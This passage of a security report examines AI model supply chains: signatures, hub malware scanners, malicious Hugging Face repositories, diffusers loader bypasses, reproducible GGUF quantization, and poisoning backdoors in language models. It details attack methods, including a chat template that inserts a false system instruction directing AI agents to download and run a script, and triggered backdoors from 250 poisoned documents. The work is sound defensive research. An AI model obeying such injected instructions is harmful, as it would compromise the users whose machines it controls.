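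Package registries that sign files have the same weakness. In *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, Nesbitt (2026) notes that a registry's signature protects users from a tampered mirror, but a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. He contrasts this with Linux distributions such as Debian, which build packages themselves from source code supplied by vetted contributors. Their signatures therefore show more than that someone uploaded a file. A model hub can't easily copy that practice, because it would have to retrain the models.

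Individual developers can sign a model with a free tool and an ordinary login. There seem to be no published figures on how many do.

Hugging Face and the common loading libraries also do not appear to check OMS signatures by default. When version 1.0 came out, Maruseac and colleagues wrote that hubs gave no indication of whether an uploaded model matched what its developers had trained. Sigstore said its tool would make it possible for hubs to check signatures and for PyTorch and TensorFlow to sign models automatically. When Hugging Face reassured users in July 2026, it did not mention publishers' signatures, which would have been good evidence if many publishers had used them.

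Few models have signatures, so users have little reason to check for them, and because almost nobody checks, developers have little reason to sign. A hub could break this deadlock by showing which publishers sign and warning users when a new version arrives without a signature. A loading library could go further and record the signer of each model, as some Python developers want installers to do for packages.

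### Stolen keys and unfamiliar signers

Someone who steals a publisher's private key can sign any model as that publisher, and users cannot tell these signatures from genuine ones. CoSAI gives this as a reason to prefer short-lived certificates. It cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of a leaked key, but that attacker changed the software during the build, so a short-lived certificate would not have helped.

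Short-lived certificates remove the long-lived key, but attackers can steal the publisher's account instead. Monitoring Sigstore's log lets a company discover a rogue insider's signature only after the fact, so Sigstore goes too far in claiming that monitoring keeps the insider from passing off new models as the company's own. Publishers who prefer a long-lived key can store it in a hardware device, which the OMS tool supports. This makes the key much harder to copy, although someone who controls the connected computer may still be able to use it.

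Users also often don't know who should have signed a model. Signatures tied to accounts help only users who already know Meta's real account, although OpenSSF claims that they end the guessing about whether a model came from "Meta" or from a spoofed account. Kaggle's design reduces the problem by allowing only authorised users to sign for an organisation, but the hub still has to decide who the real organisation is.

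Converted copies make this harder because volunteers who compress a lab's model have to sign the result themselves, and users may never have heard of them.

For its original weights, a lab can publish its signing identity on its website and in the paper that describes the model, and keep using that identity for later releases. A company can then enter the identity in its deployment policy once, and its servers can refuse anything from that lab that is unsigned or signed under a different identity.

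## Scanning and restricted loading on Hugging Face

Few models on Hugging Face seem to have a publisher's signature, so most users rely instead on scanners, which search the files for malicious content, and restricted loaders, which block code that comes with a model. In 2026 attackers and security researchers got past both defences.

### How a download can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects. One instruction fetches a Python function by name, and another calls it with arguments from the file. In a legitimate model, the function might reassemble a table of weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it while the model is still loading. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes pickle as the most popular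 format for pre-trained models. The Keras framework also lets a model include pieces of Python, called Lambda layers, which Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* gives as a second example of an exploitable format.

Some models need code that the standard libraries lack, so their publishers put Python files in the repository beside the weights. Hugging Face's libraries are meant to run these files only if the user enables the trust_remote_code option. A publisher can also ask users to run a script themselves, supposedly to set up the model.

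The chat template, which is easier to overlook, is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. It runs before every reply. A project description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, warns that a template run without a sandbox may be able to execute any code on the computer. Even in a sandbox, a template can add text to the conversation that the user never sees.

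The Safetensors format holds only a model's weights and a short description of their layout. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) lists it among the formats that prevent code execution by design. But running a model also requires code, which has to come from either an installed library or the repository.

| Route | When the code runs | If the weights are in safetensors |
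|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | When a program loads the weights | No longer possible |
| Custom code in the repository | When a library builds the model | Still possible |
| Loader script | When the user starts it | Still possible |
| Chat template | Before every reply | Still possible |

### Hugging Face's scanners

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file in a repository at each commit. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) lists four scanners that it uses. ClamAV, an antivirus program, checks all files. PickleScan lists the functions that a pickle file would fetch and flags suspicious ones. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog supply the other two, and JFrog's tries to determine whether any code it finds is harmful. Since October 2025 the hub has also displayed results from VirusTotal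 (2025), a service that combines many antivirus engines.

If a scanner marks a file as unsafe, the hub warns users and advises the owner to remove it. A file with no badge has not necessarily passed, because the scan may be waiting or running, or may have ended in an error.

### The false Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that detects and redacts personal information in text. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) gives the real repository as openai/privacy-filter. An impostor created Open-OSS/privacy-filter and copied OpenAI's model description almost word for word.

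HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the false page differed by telling users to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems. The Python script began with decoy code, including fake training output, then called a function whose name suggested that it verified checksums. This function switched off the security checks on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and passed it to PowerShell, a Windows command shell. The attacker could change that command without touching the repository. The eventual payload stole browser passwords, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets.

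The repository reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both figures almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. This is good evidence that the likes were fake, but it doesn't show how many downloads were real or how many people ran the script on Windows.

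HiddenLayer reported the repository on 7 May, and Hugging Face removed it. HiddenLayer also found six more repositories, uploaded on 24 April under another account, with a nearly identical script that got its command from the same address.

Open-OSS could have validly signed its files under its own name, so a signature would have helped only users who expected OpenAI's signing identity. A user who mistook Open-OSS for OpenAI's open-source branch would have seen the check pass. An accurate provenance record would have traced the files to Open-OSS, but the web address already showed that account name.

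A restricted loader would have done nothing, because users started the script themselves, outside any model-loading library.

A scanner had the best chance of catching this attack, because a script that disables connection security and passes downloaded text to PowerShell is suspicious in any model repository. Yet the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, even though Hugging Face scans every file. An antivirus program that looks for known malware may have had little to detect, because the password stealer was on another server.

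File scanning is even less useful when Hugging Face hosts only an advertisement for malware stored elsewhere. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign from late November 2026 in which JFrog found 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces that led visitors through GitHub to malware on an outside website.

### Two views of one repository in diffusers

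Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It has about seven million downloads a month. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, showed that a repository could run its own code through the library even if the user had not set trust_remote_code. The library loaded a model in two stages:

1. It downloaded the configuration file, checked whether the model called for custom code, and downloaded the remaining files.
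2. It read the configuration again from disk, worked out which code the model needed, and ran that code.

Only the first stage included the permission check. One flaw arose because the two stages used different rules to identify custom code. A file with a certain name counted as custom code only in the second stage, so its code ran without the check. An attacker could use this to run any program on the user's machine and still return a working model, with nothing unusual in the configuration.

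Another flaw was that the library requested the configuration and the remaining files separately, and by default each request fetched the newest version of the repository. If the owner changed the repository between the requests, the library checked one version and ran another. In Zaban and Shani's tests, the attacker had about 0.3 seconds to make the change. An attacker could not easily target a particular user, but could repeatedly switch a popular repository to a malicious version and back. If 100,000 people a day downloaded the model for the first time, evenly spread at about one every 0.9 seconds, one switch an hour would catch about eight of them a day.

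Three related variants avoided the check in other ways. For example, if a user loaded a model from a folder on disk, the library skipped the download stage and therefore the check.

Zaban and Shani reported the two flaws they had found on 19 March. Hugging Face fixed all the variants about six weeks later in version 0.38.0, nearly three months before the researchers published their account. According to Fluid Attacks' *Remote command execution In diffusers*, the permission check is now at the one point all such code must pass through. This is a better design than adding a check to each route, because a developer who creates a new route cannot forget the check.

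They also found a timing flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for text models. If a user has already allowed a repository's code to run, the library may fetch a newer version than the one it first looked up, print a warning, and run it anyway. Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw.

The restricted loader in diffusers was itself vulnerable, so users would have needed another defence. A scanner could have examined the oddly named file, but it would probably have been too slow to stop the timing attack, because Hugging Face's scans can take a few minutes and the attacker could have withdrawn the malicious version by then.

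Checking a signature on the downloaded directory and loading those same files would have protected a team from an attacker who had stolen only the publisher's hub account, but not from a malicious publisher.

A provenance record with the exact commit would have helped users who requested that commit, because both requests would then have fetched the same version. Zaban and Shani recommend pinning versions this way. Pinning does not protect against the file-name flaw, which can be exploited without changing the repository.

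### Malware after the last tensor

GGUF is the usual format for language models that people run on their own computers. A GGUF file begins with a header that contains the chat template, followed by a table of tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the weights) and then the weights. The common programs for running these models read only the parts that the table lists and ignore anything after the last tensor without warning.

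*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. The scan, published under the name malspark, found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times by the next day.

Two models came from an account called Mir2k. In each model file, after the last tensor, the attacker had hidden a Windows program that gave him remote control of the user's computer. The chat templates were harmless at first, but on 26 November he replaced them with ones that made the models begin every reply with a command for the user to paste into PowerShell. The command extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it.

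The other three came from an account called timdedid and had no hidden program. If a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction directing any AI agent with access to PowerShell to download and run a script.

The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads, and he acknowledges that Hugging Face does not count people. The number of infected computers was probably much lower. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives figures for each model, which total 1,946 downloads for the Mir2k pair. The attacker had activated that pair's templates only a day before the count, so most of those copies probably had the harmless version. Loading the files also ran nothing by itself. The user had to paste the command or have given an agent permission to run commands. 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, published by the Hong Kong news site HK01,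 reported that total downloads had risen to 2,807 by 29 November, by which time Hugging Face had removed all five repositories.

According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files. In one model, the attacker had compressed the hidden program, which removed the byte patterns that scanners look for. In the other, the attacker had added about half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would have missed it. Fogel (2025) had described poisoned templates 16 months earlier in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*.

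Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, calculates where the weights should end and reports any bytes beyond that point, so it does not need to recognise the malware. A program that loads GGUF files could apply the same rule and refuse any file with extra bytes, as the safetensors loader already does. This check would have blocked both Mir2k models but accepted the timdedid models, whose templates only added text. Some common GGUF programs already run templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system, but both attacks worked within its limits.

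Signatures would have helped little here, because Mir2k could have signed the harmless and malicious versions with the same identity, and a user comparing the signers would have seen no difference. A user who had pinned the first version's digest would have kept the harmless template, but the hidden program would still have been on disk. A provenance record naming the original weights and the conversion settings could have helped, because someone could have repeated the conversion and found that the published file was too long.

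### Measured misses and false alarms

Ali and Case built a scanner called ModelShield, which runs each model in a separate process and records what the model asks the operating system to do. They used it on 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious ones, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face.

They then tried four scanners that examine files without running them. The table compares the results on those 41 models with results on a published test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless models.

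| Scanner | Caught, of 41 new uploads | Caught, of 84 in the test set | Wrongly flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 (89%) | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 (94%) | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 (2%) | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 (98%) | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 (100%) | 47 (56%) | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score on the new uploads means little because the 41 models it was scored on are the ones it found. Its 56% on the test set is also hard to interpret because most of the models it missed either failed to run or did something harmless, such as printing a message.

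More worryingly, ModelScan and PickleScan both did well on the published malware but much worse on the new uploads. An attacker can test a file on these free scanners before uploading it, and the scanners' developers have probably studied many of the published examples.

One of the 41 models gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. It had 108 downloads over three days before ModelShield flagged it, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had detected it. The model was presented as a version of Qwen2, which should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes. Comparing the two sizes would have been enough to raise suspicion.

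Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two earlier malicious models that apparently stayed on the hub longer, for more than eight months. Their pickle files were deliberately broken. PickleScan stopped with an error at the broken part and did not report the dangerous functions before it, although Python would still have run them. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner.

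False alarms are far more common than misses. Ali and Case ran the four file scanners on 10,000 models, and 565 were flagged by at least one scanner. They checked those 565 by hand and judged 8 to be malicious and 557 to be false alarms. ModelShield found 5 of the 8.

The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. These figures are based on warnings and don't measure how many models are malicious. JFrog, which supplies one of the hub's scanners, cautions in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that some models marked "Dangerous" are harmless and some malicious ones have no such mark.

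### How many alarms a hub can check

A scanner that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless models would raise about 3,270 false alarms across 3.27 million repositories. If it also caught all five models that malspark reported, about one in every 655 alarms would be for one of those five.

A larger share of the same scanner's alarms would be real if the malware it searched for were more common. In Ali and Case's sample, 8 of 10,000 models were malicious. A scanner that caught all 8 and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would raise 18 alarms, nearly half of them real.

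Actual scanners have a much higher error rate than that. Ali and Case combined four scanners, and the combination wrongly flagged about 5.6% of harmless models. If the sample was typical, that would mean some 182,000 false alarms across the hub. At five minutes each, one person would need more than seven working years to check them, compared with about seven weeks for 3,270.

A hub has to clear the backlog only once, and new uploads are easier to manage. Ali and Case's 105,000 Hugging Face models arrived over 42 days, or 2,500 a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean two or three false alarms a day, which one person could easily handle. At 5.6%, there would be about 140 a day, or nearly 12 hours of work.

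A hub could reduce the number of alarms by flagging only files that several scanners agree on, but it would then miss malware that only one of them can detect. It could also run the flagged models in isolation, as ModelShield does, and have a person review only those that misbehave. This would take little computing time, since ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, but it would miss a model that does harm only when given a particular input.

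### Forbidding code

A scanner has to decide whether code is harmful, which often depends on how the model uses it. ModelScan and PickleScan flagged the 16 harmless models in the test set because of a common Python function that ordinary models also use. If the scanners allowed the function, attackers could use it too. ReversingLabs, which found the two broken pickle files, says a list of dangerous functions is never complete.

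A loader can refuse all code except what a model is known to need. PickleBall, a research tool, works out from a library's source code which functions a given type of model needs to load, and blocks all others. In Ali and Case's comparison, it blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 51 of the 252 harmless ones, about 20%.

Wrongly refusing to load a safe model is less harmful than failing to detect malware in a scan. When a scanner misses malware, the attacker's code runs and the user may never find out, whereas a user notices a refused model immediately, before any harm is done. The risk is that the user then turns off the restriction to get the model working, which only requires setting `trust_remote_code=True`.

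Restricted loaders also have bugs, as in diffusers. PyTorch now uses a restricted pickle loader by default, and Pradhan and colleagues reported what they believe is the first attack to bypass it. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in loading tools advertised as secure, including Keras's "safe mode". Each flaw let a model run arbitrary code. In their survey, labels such as "safe mode" also made users more trusting.

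Safetensors is safer than a restricted pickle loader because the format has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader does not have to tell permitted calls from forbidden ones. This protection covers only the weights file, and a team still has to set rules for the rest of the repository.

A company could accept only safetensors weights, keep trust_remote_code off, pin every model to an exact commit, and forbid staff to run scripts from model repositories. It would have to give up some models or make exceptions for them, which it could check with scanners and human review. For GGUF files, it could reject any bytes after the last tensor and replace the chat template with one its own staff had reviewed, as ThreatRoundup recommends.

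Under these rules the company would have avoided the attacks by Open-OSS, Mir2k and timdedid, though not any harmful behaviour in the weights themselves.

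## Checking quantized models by recomputing them

Safe file formats and loading rules don't show whether the weights in a file match those the lab trained. People who run models on their own computers usually use quantized copies, whose weights differ from the originals. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model smaller and usually a little less accurate. According to llama.cpp's *quantize*, the manual for a widely used conversion program, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4.9 gigabytes at an average of 4.9 bits.

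Someone other than the lab often makes the quantized copy. On Hugging Face, *Qwen3.5 397B A17B GGUF* is one converter's page for a model from the Chinese developer Qwen, and it offers versions from 89 to 194 gibibytes. The page also mentions GGUF files from three other converters. Some developers, such as IBM for selected Granite models, convert their own models and could sign the results, but a lab's signature doesn't cover a copy that someone else made.

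### What the converter's signature shows

The converter could sign the GGUF file, but a valid signature wouldn't show that the file was a faithful conversion of the lab's weights, because a dishonest converter could alter the weights and then sign the result.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes a missing link between two signatures. The lab signs the original model and the converter signs the quantized copy, but neither signature shows that the copy came from the original. To establish that, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

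### Reproducible builds

Linux distributions have a similar problem, since their users run compiled programs, not the source code that developers publish. Reproducible builds let outsiders check those programs by rebuilding them, but according to Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, they need the same source code, build environment and build instructions. The environment usually consists of the tools, their versions and the operating system's configuration. Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* recommends publishing a description of it with each package, because a new compiler version is likely to produce different output.

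Debian, a large Linux distribution, has worked on this for about a decade. Liu and Tsai cite its continuous tests, in which more than 96% of packages came out identical even when the testers varied the environment. Much of the remaining variation comes from incidental details like timestamps and folder names, which developers can remove or standardise. They can record the rest of the environment so that others can recreate it.

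Quantization seems well suited to checking by recomputation. Unlike training, it runs on an ordinary processor, and the same program on the same machine produces the same file every time. But an honest conversion on a different machine can produce different weights.

### Why two honest conversions can differ

llama.cpp's common formats store weights in small blocks. For each block the program picks a step size, called the scale, and stores every weight as a whole number of steps. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.32, −0.11, 0.58 and 0.04 (real blocks are larger, and some formats also store an offset). The program might consider two scales:

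| Scale | Stored codes | Weights read back | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3, −1, 6, 0 | 0.30, −0.10, 0.60, 0 | 0.0025 |
| 0.11 | 3, −1, 5, 0 | 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0 | 0.0026 |

It picks 0.10, which has the smaller error, but only just.

The choice can also depend on calibration data. llama.cpp includes a tool that runs a model on sample text and produces an importance matrix, or imatrix, which makes errors in some weights count more than errors in others. If the first weight in the example counts double, the totals become 0.0029 and 0.0027, and the program picks 0.11.

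The computer's arithmetic can also decide a near tie, leading to a different scale and different codes. Some processors can multiply and add in one operation that rounds only once. If a computer keeps two significant digits, 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6 comes to 0.10 when it rounds the product to 1.7 first, and 0.09 when it rounds only at the end. A compiler setting called floating-point contraction determines whether the program uses the combined operation.

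Liu and Tsai tested this by converting the same model on an x86 computer (the usual processor design for PCs and servers) and an arm64 computer (the design Apple now uses). With default settings, the two computers produced different files for three of four formats. The fourth, Q8_0, doesn't search for a scale in this way, and its files matched. When they turned contraction off on both computers, the files matched for all four formats.

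Turning contraction off seems to barely reduce the model's quality. On a standard text, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The test covered only one model and one format. A developer proposed turning contraction off in llama.cpp in July 2026, but the proposal was still open in September.

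### What 198 popular repositories disclosed

Liu and Tsai wanted to know how many of the GGUF files people download an outsider could re-derive. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They picked one file from each, preferring Q4_K_M (a popular format that averages nearly five bits per weight), and read its header without downloading the rest.

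Their protocol required the source weights, the conversion program's version, any calibration data, and a record of the program's build environment. They also searched all 198 model cards, the pages where publishers describe their models, for this information.

| What an outsider could find | Repositories, of 198 |
|---|---|
| Source weights and any calibration data | 148 |
| The same, with full-precision weights as a GGUF file in the repository | 111 |
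| llama.cpp release, stated on the model card | 19 |
| Compiler, processor type and contraction setting | 0 |
| Everything the protocol required | 0 |

The figure of 148 is an upper limit because a model trained further before conversion was counted if its parent model's weights were public, even though those are not the weights that were converted.

The result of 0 out of 198 measures what publishers disclosed, not whether the files can be reproduced. The zero was close to inevitable because the GGUF format has no standard field for the build environment. The specification from ggml, the project behind the format, has fields for the name of the person who quantized the model, its source and its parent models, but none for the compiler or its settings. It allows custom fields, so a converter could start recording this information without a new version of the format.

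An outsider can also guess the environment. If the recomputed file matches, this is as convincing as a match based on a record, because an altered file would almost certainly not match. Liu and Tsai reproduced three of the sampled Q4_K_M files this way from public information, so a determined checker could reproduce at least 3 in 198. A mismatch is much harder to interpret, because it could mean tampering or a wrong guess.

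### Eight files from one publisher

For a closer test, Liu and Tsai chose four Qwen repositories from bartowski, a Hugging Face account that discloses more than most. It publishes its full-precision GGUF files and calibration data, and its model cards name the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce a Q4_K_M file and a Q8_0 file from each repository.

Using only the card's information, the published inputs and llama.cpp's standard settings, they could reproduce one of the Q8_0 files and none of the Q4_K_M files. They then supplied two further details: the contraction setting and the recipe, which lists the format used for each tensor.

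A name such as "Q4_K_M" does not fully specify the recipe. Qwen's *llama.cpp* explains that a converter can mix formats within one model to reduce the error for a small increase in size. For the three Qwen3.5 models, bartowski kept some tensors at 32 bits and stored others at 5, 6 or 8 bits where the standard recipe would have used a different format. The GGUF header records these choices, so a checker can copy them from the published file. Copying them from a suspect file does not hide changes to the weights, which would still cause a mismatch.

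| Files | Card alone | With both details, x86 | With both details, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 2B and 4B, Q4_K_M | None match | All match | All match |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q4_K_M | No match | No match | No match |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, Q8_0 | None match | Both match | One tensor differs in each |
| Qwen3.5 4B, Q8_0 | No match | Match | Match |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Q8_0 | Match | Match | Match |

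In total, 7 of 8 files match on x86 and 5 of 8 on arm64. The two extra failures on arm64 are harmless. Each comes from a tensor with all-zero blocks, which the two types of processor store as different codes for the same numbers. An exact comparison counts these as mismatches, so a record should include the processor type.

The check failed more seriously on the 7B model's Q4_K_M file. Its publisher used an older llama.cpp release, which adapts the conversion code to the processor of the machine it is built on. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations, and the best reproduced only 170 of the model's 339 tensors. Unless the publisher still has the original machine or remembers its details, nobody may be able to check the file.

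The recipe mattered just as much in two further tests. The 0.8B repository offered its model in 23 formats, and Liu and Tsai reproduced all of them with the recipe but none from the format's name alone. For an IBM Granite model from the same publisher, all 363 tensors in the Q4_K_M file matched with the recipe and 263 without it.

Calibration data was harder to recreate. The card for the 0.8B model linked to the sample text, so Liu and Tsai ran the model on it to make their own imatrix. None of its 186 entries exactly matched the published values. The differences were typically about 0.006%, but using the new imatrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. Publishers therefore have to release the imatrix itself, not just the sample text.

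All these tests started from the full-precision GGUF file that bartowski had made from the lab's release. A dishonest converter could have altered the weights while making that file. Liu and Tsai checked this step for only one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, and reproduced the full-precision file bit for bit from Qwen's own files. This suggests that outsiders can trace a copy back to weights that a lab has signed.

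Every repository in these tests came from one unusually open publisher, so the success rate is probably weak evidence about the other 60. The tests do show that the missing details are small. A converter who keeps the imatrix could record everything else in a short text file.

### What a conversion record must contain

Liu and Tsai propose that converters sign a manifest of their inputs. An OpenSSF Model Signing manifest lists the files in a release, while this one would say what went into making a file. It would cover five things:

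| Input | What the manifest records | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights | Digest of the full-precision file | To start from the same model |
| Recipe | Format of every tensor | The format's name leaves some choices open |
| Calibration data | Digest of the exact imatrix | Making it again gives different values |
| Environment | llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type, contraction setting | Each can change the stored weights |
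| Non-weight files | Tokenizer, chat template and other metadata | They are part of the GGUF file and affect the model's replies |

Existing formats cover only part of this. A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, records digests of the source weights, the quantized file and the conversion program. The program's digest identifies one copy of the program, but someone with another kind of computer can't use the digest to build an equivalent. The draft also doesn't require the imatrix. SLSA's provenance format has general fields that could hold this missing information, but it doesn't require converters to put it there. A tool called ggufpacker already packages the inputs to a conversion and publishes attestations that other machines have reproduced the result.

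With a manifest, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The converter publishes the GGUF file and the signed manifest, and makes the inputs available.
2. An independent rebuilder downloads the inputs, checks their digests and repeats the conversion.
3. The rebuilder compares the result with the published file and signs a statement that they match or differ.
4. The rebuilder enters the statement in a transparency log.
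5. A user looks up the digest of the GGUF file and accepts the file if a trusted rebuilder has reported a match.

A user who rebuilds the quantized model has a good copy and doesn't need the stranger's. Rebuilding therefore mainly benefits other people who download the same file. Those people are then trusting the rebuilders instead, so it helps if several independent rebuilders agree.

The comparison has to cover the whole file. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors in their trial because llama.cpp writes a local folder path into the metadata when a converter uses an imatrix. That was reasonable for their question, but a rebuilder who did the same would miss a poisoned chat template or a program hidden after the last tensor, like those found on Hugging Face in November. The rebuilder should replace the path with a standard value before comparing the files.

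### Why a close match is not enough

When a recomputed file differs slightly from the published one, running both models on the same questions and comparing their answers is not a reliable way to check for tampering. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, showed that a single model's benchmark results can change with the configuration of the system that runs it, so small differences in behaviour are weak evidence of tampering. A hidden change also might not affect the answers to any of the chosen questions.

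Comparing the weights is more precise. Liu and Tsai measured how far weights moved between two honest conversions, in standard deviations of each tensor's weights. For a Q4_K_M file, converting in another environment changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. An attacker who changes a stored code by one step typically moves that weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as far. A checker could therefore count the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations and raise an alarm if there are too many.

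The test reliably detected randomly placed changes to 0.02% of the weights when the checker knew which two environments to compare. A checker who doesn't know how the converter built the program has to tolerate more honest variation, which raised the threshold to about 0.2%. At that threshold, roughly two million changes could go undetected in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

An attacker would choose weights deliberately. Liu and Tsai changed part of the table that links each word to the model's internal numbers, keeping every change below 0.1 units. The altered model continued "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical tests detected the change. The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried, failing on "two plus two equals". These results show that a check cannot rely on closeness when an attacker can choose where to make changes.

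An exact comparison doesn't have this weakness, because changing one code in one block changes the file's digest. But it only works if honest conversions match exactly, so the contraction setting matters for security even though it hardly affects the model's quality.

### Checking a random sample

A checker could save work by recomputing only part of the file. Divide it into N units, such as the groups of 256 weights that llama.cpp's formats use, and suppose that an attacker has altered m of them. A randomly chosen unit is unaltered with probability 1 − m/N. If the checker draws k units independently, the probability that all of them are unaltered is (1 − m/N)^k. The probability of finding at least one altered unit is therefore

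1 − (1 − m/N)^k.

If 1% of the units are altered, the probability that 299 random checks find at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^299, or just over 95%. This probability depends on the share of units altered and not on the size of the model, so 299 checks would be enough even for a huge model.

The attacker decides how many units to alter, however. A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million units:

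| Altered units | Share of the file | Checks for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 2,700 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.0004% | About 810,000 |
| 1 | 0.000004% | About 26 million |

The last figure assumes that the checker never draws the same unit twice, because the formula would otherwise require more checks than there are units. To find a single altered unit with 95% probability, the checker has to recompute 95% of the file.

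The change that made the model answer "hot" affected one row of one table, which fills only a few units in a model of that size, so a sample of 299 units would almost certainly miss it. Sampling also saves less than it seems to, because the checker has to confirm that the source weights are the right ones. Checking them against an ordinary digest requires downloading the whole source file, which is about 14 gigabytes for a model of this size. Once the checker has the file, it makes more sense to recompute everything.

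### Malicious source weights

Recomputing a conversion can expose a dishonest converter, but it can't detect a backdoor in the original weights. Every honest rebuilder will get the same file and report a match, just as they would when rebuilding malicious source code. The files will also match if the converter chose calibration data to make the model worse in some particular way, because rebuilders use the imatrix identified in the manifest.

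Testing the original model before conversion may not help either. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) prepared models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved after an ordinary GGUF conversion. A test for this has to use the quantized file that users will run.

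## Backdoored models with valid signatures

A lab can build a backdoor into its own model without knowing it. Suppose it trains a language model on text from the public web, where a stranger has planted a few hundred pages that teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. The model behaves normally without the phrase, so the lab doesn't notice the backdoor. It signs the weights and publishes them with a truthful account of the training run.

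A customer's checks on a model all pass. The signature is valid and comes from the lab's account. Every digest in the manifest matches, because nobody changed the files after the lab signed them. The account of the run names the right code, machines and dataset, and a malware scan finds no code in the weights. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a matching digest does not show that the stated procedure produced the weights, but in this example the account of the run is true.

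### Poisoning with 250 documents

Earlier studies of poisoned web text assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On that assumption, large models would be fairly safe, because most attackers couldn't plant enough text to make up 0.1% of a huge dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

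The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor was for the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, including extra runs with half or double the usual data and three repeats of every configuration.

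The researchers then gave the models ordinary text with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity of what the models wrote next. A rise of more than 50 when the trigger was present meant the text had visibly broken down. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models, and 0.0035% of the tokens used to train the smallest. If the attack's success had depended on this percentage, an attacker would have needed about 5,400 documents to poison the largest models.

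Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor more harmful than one that makes a model output gibberish. They inserted it during fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

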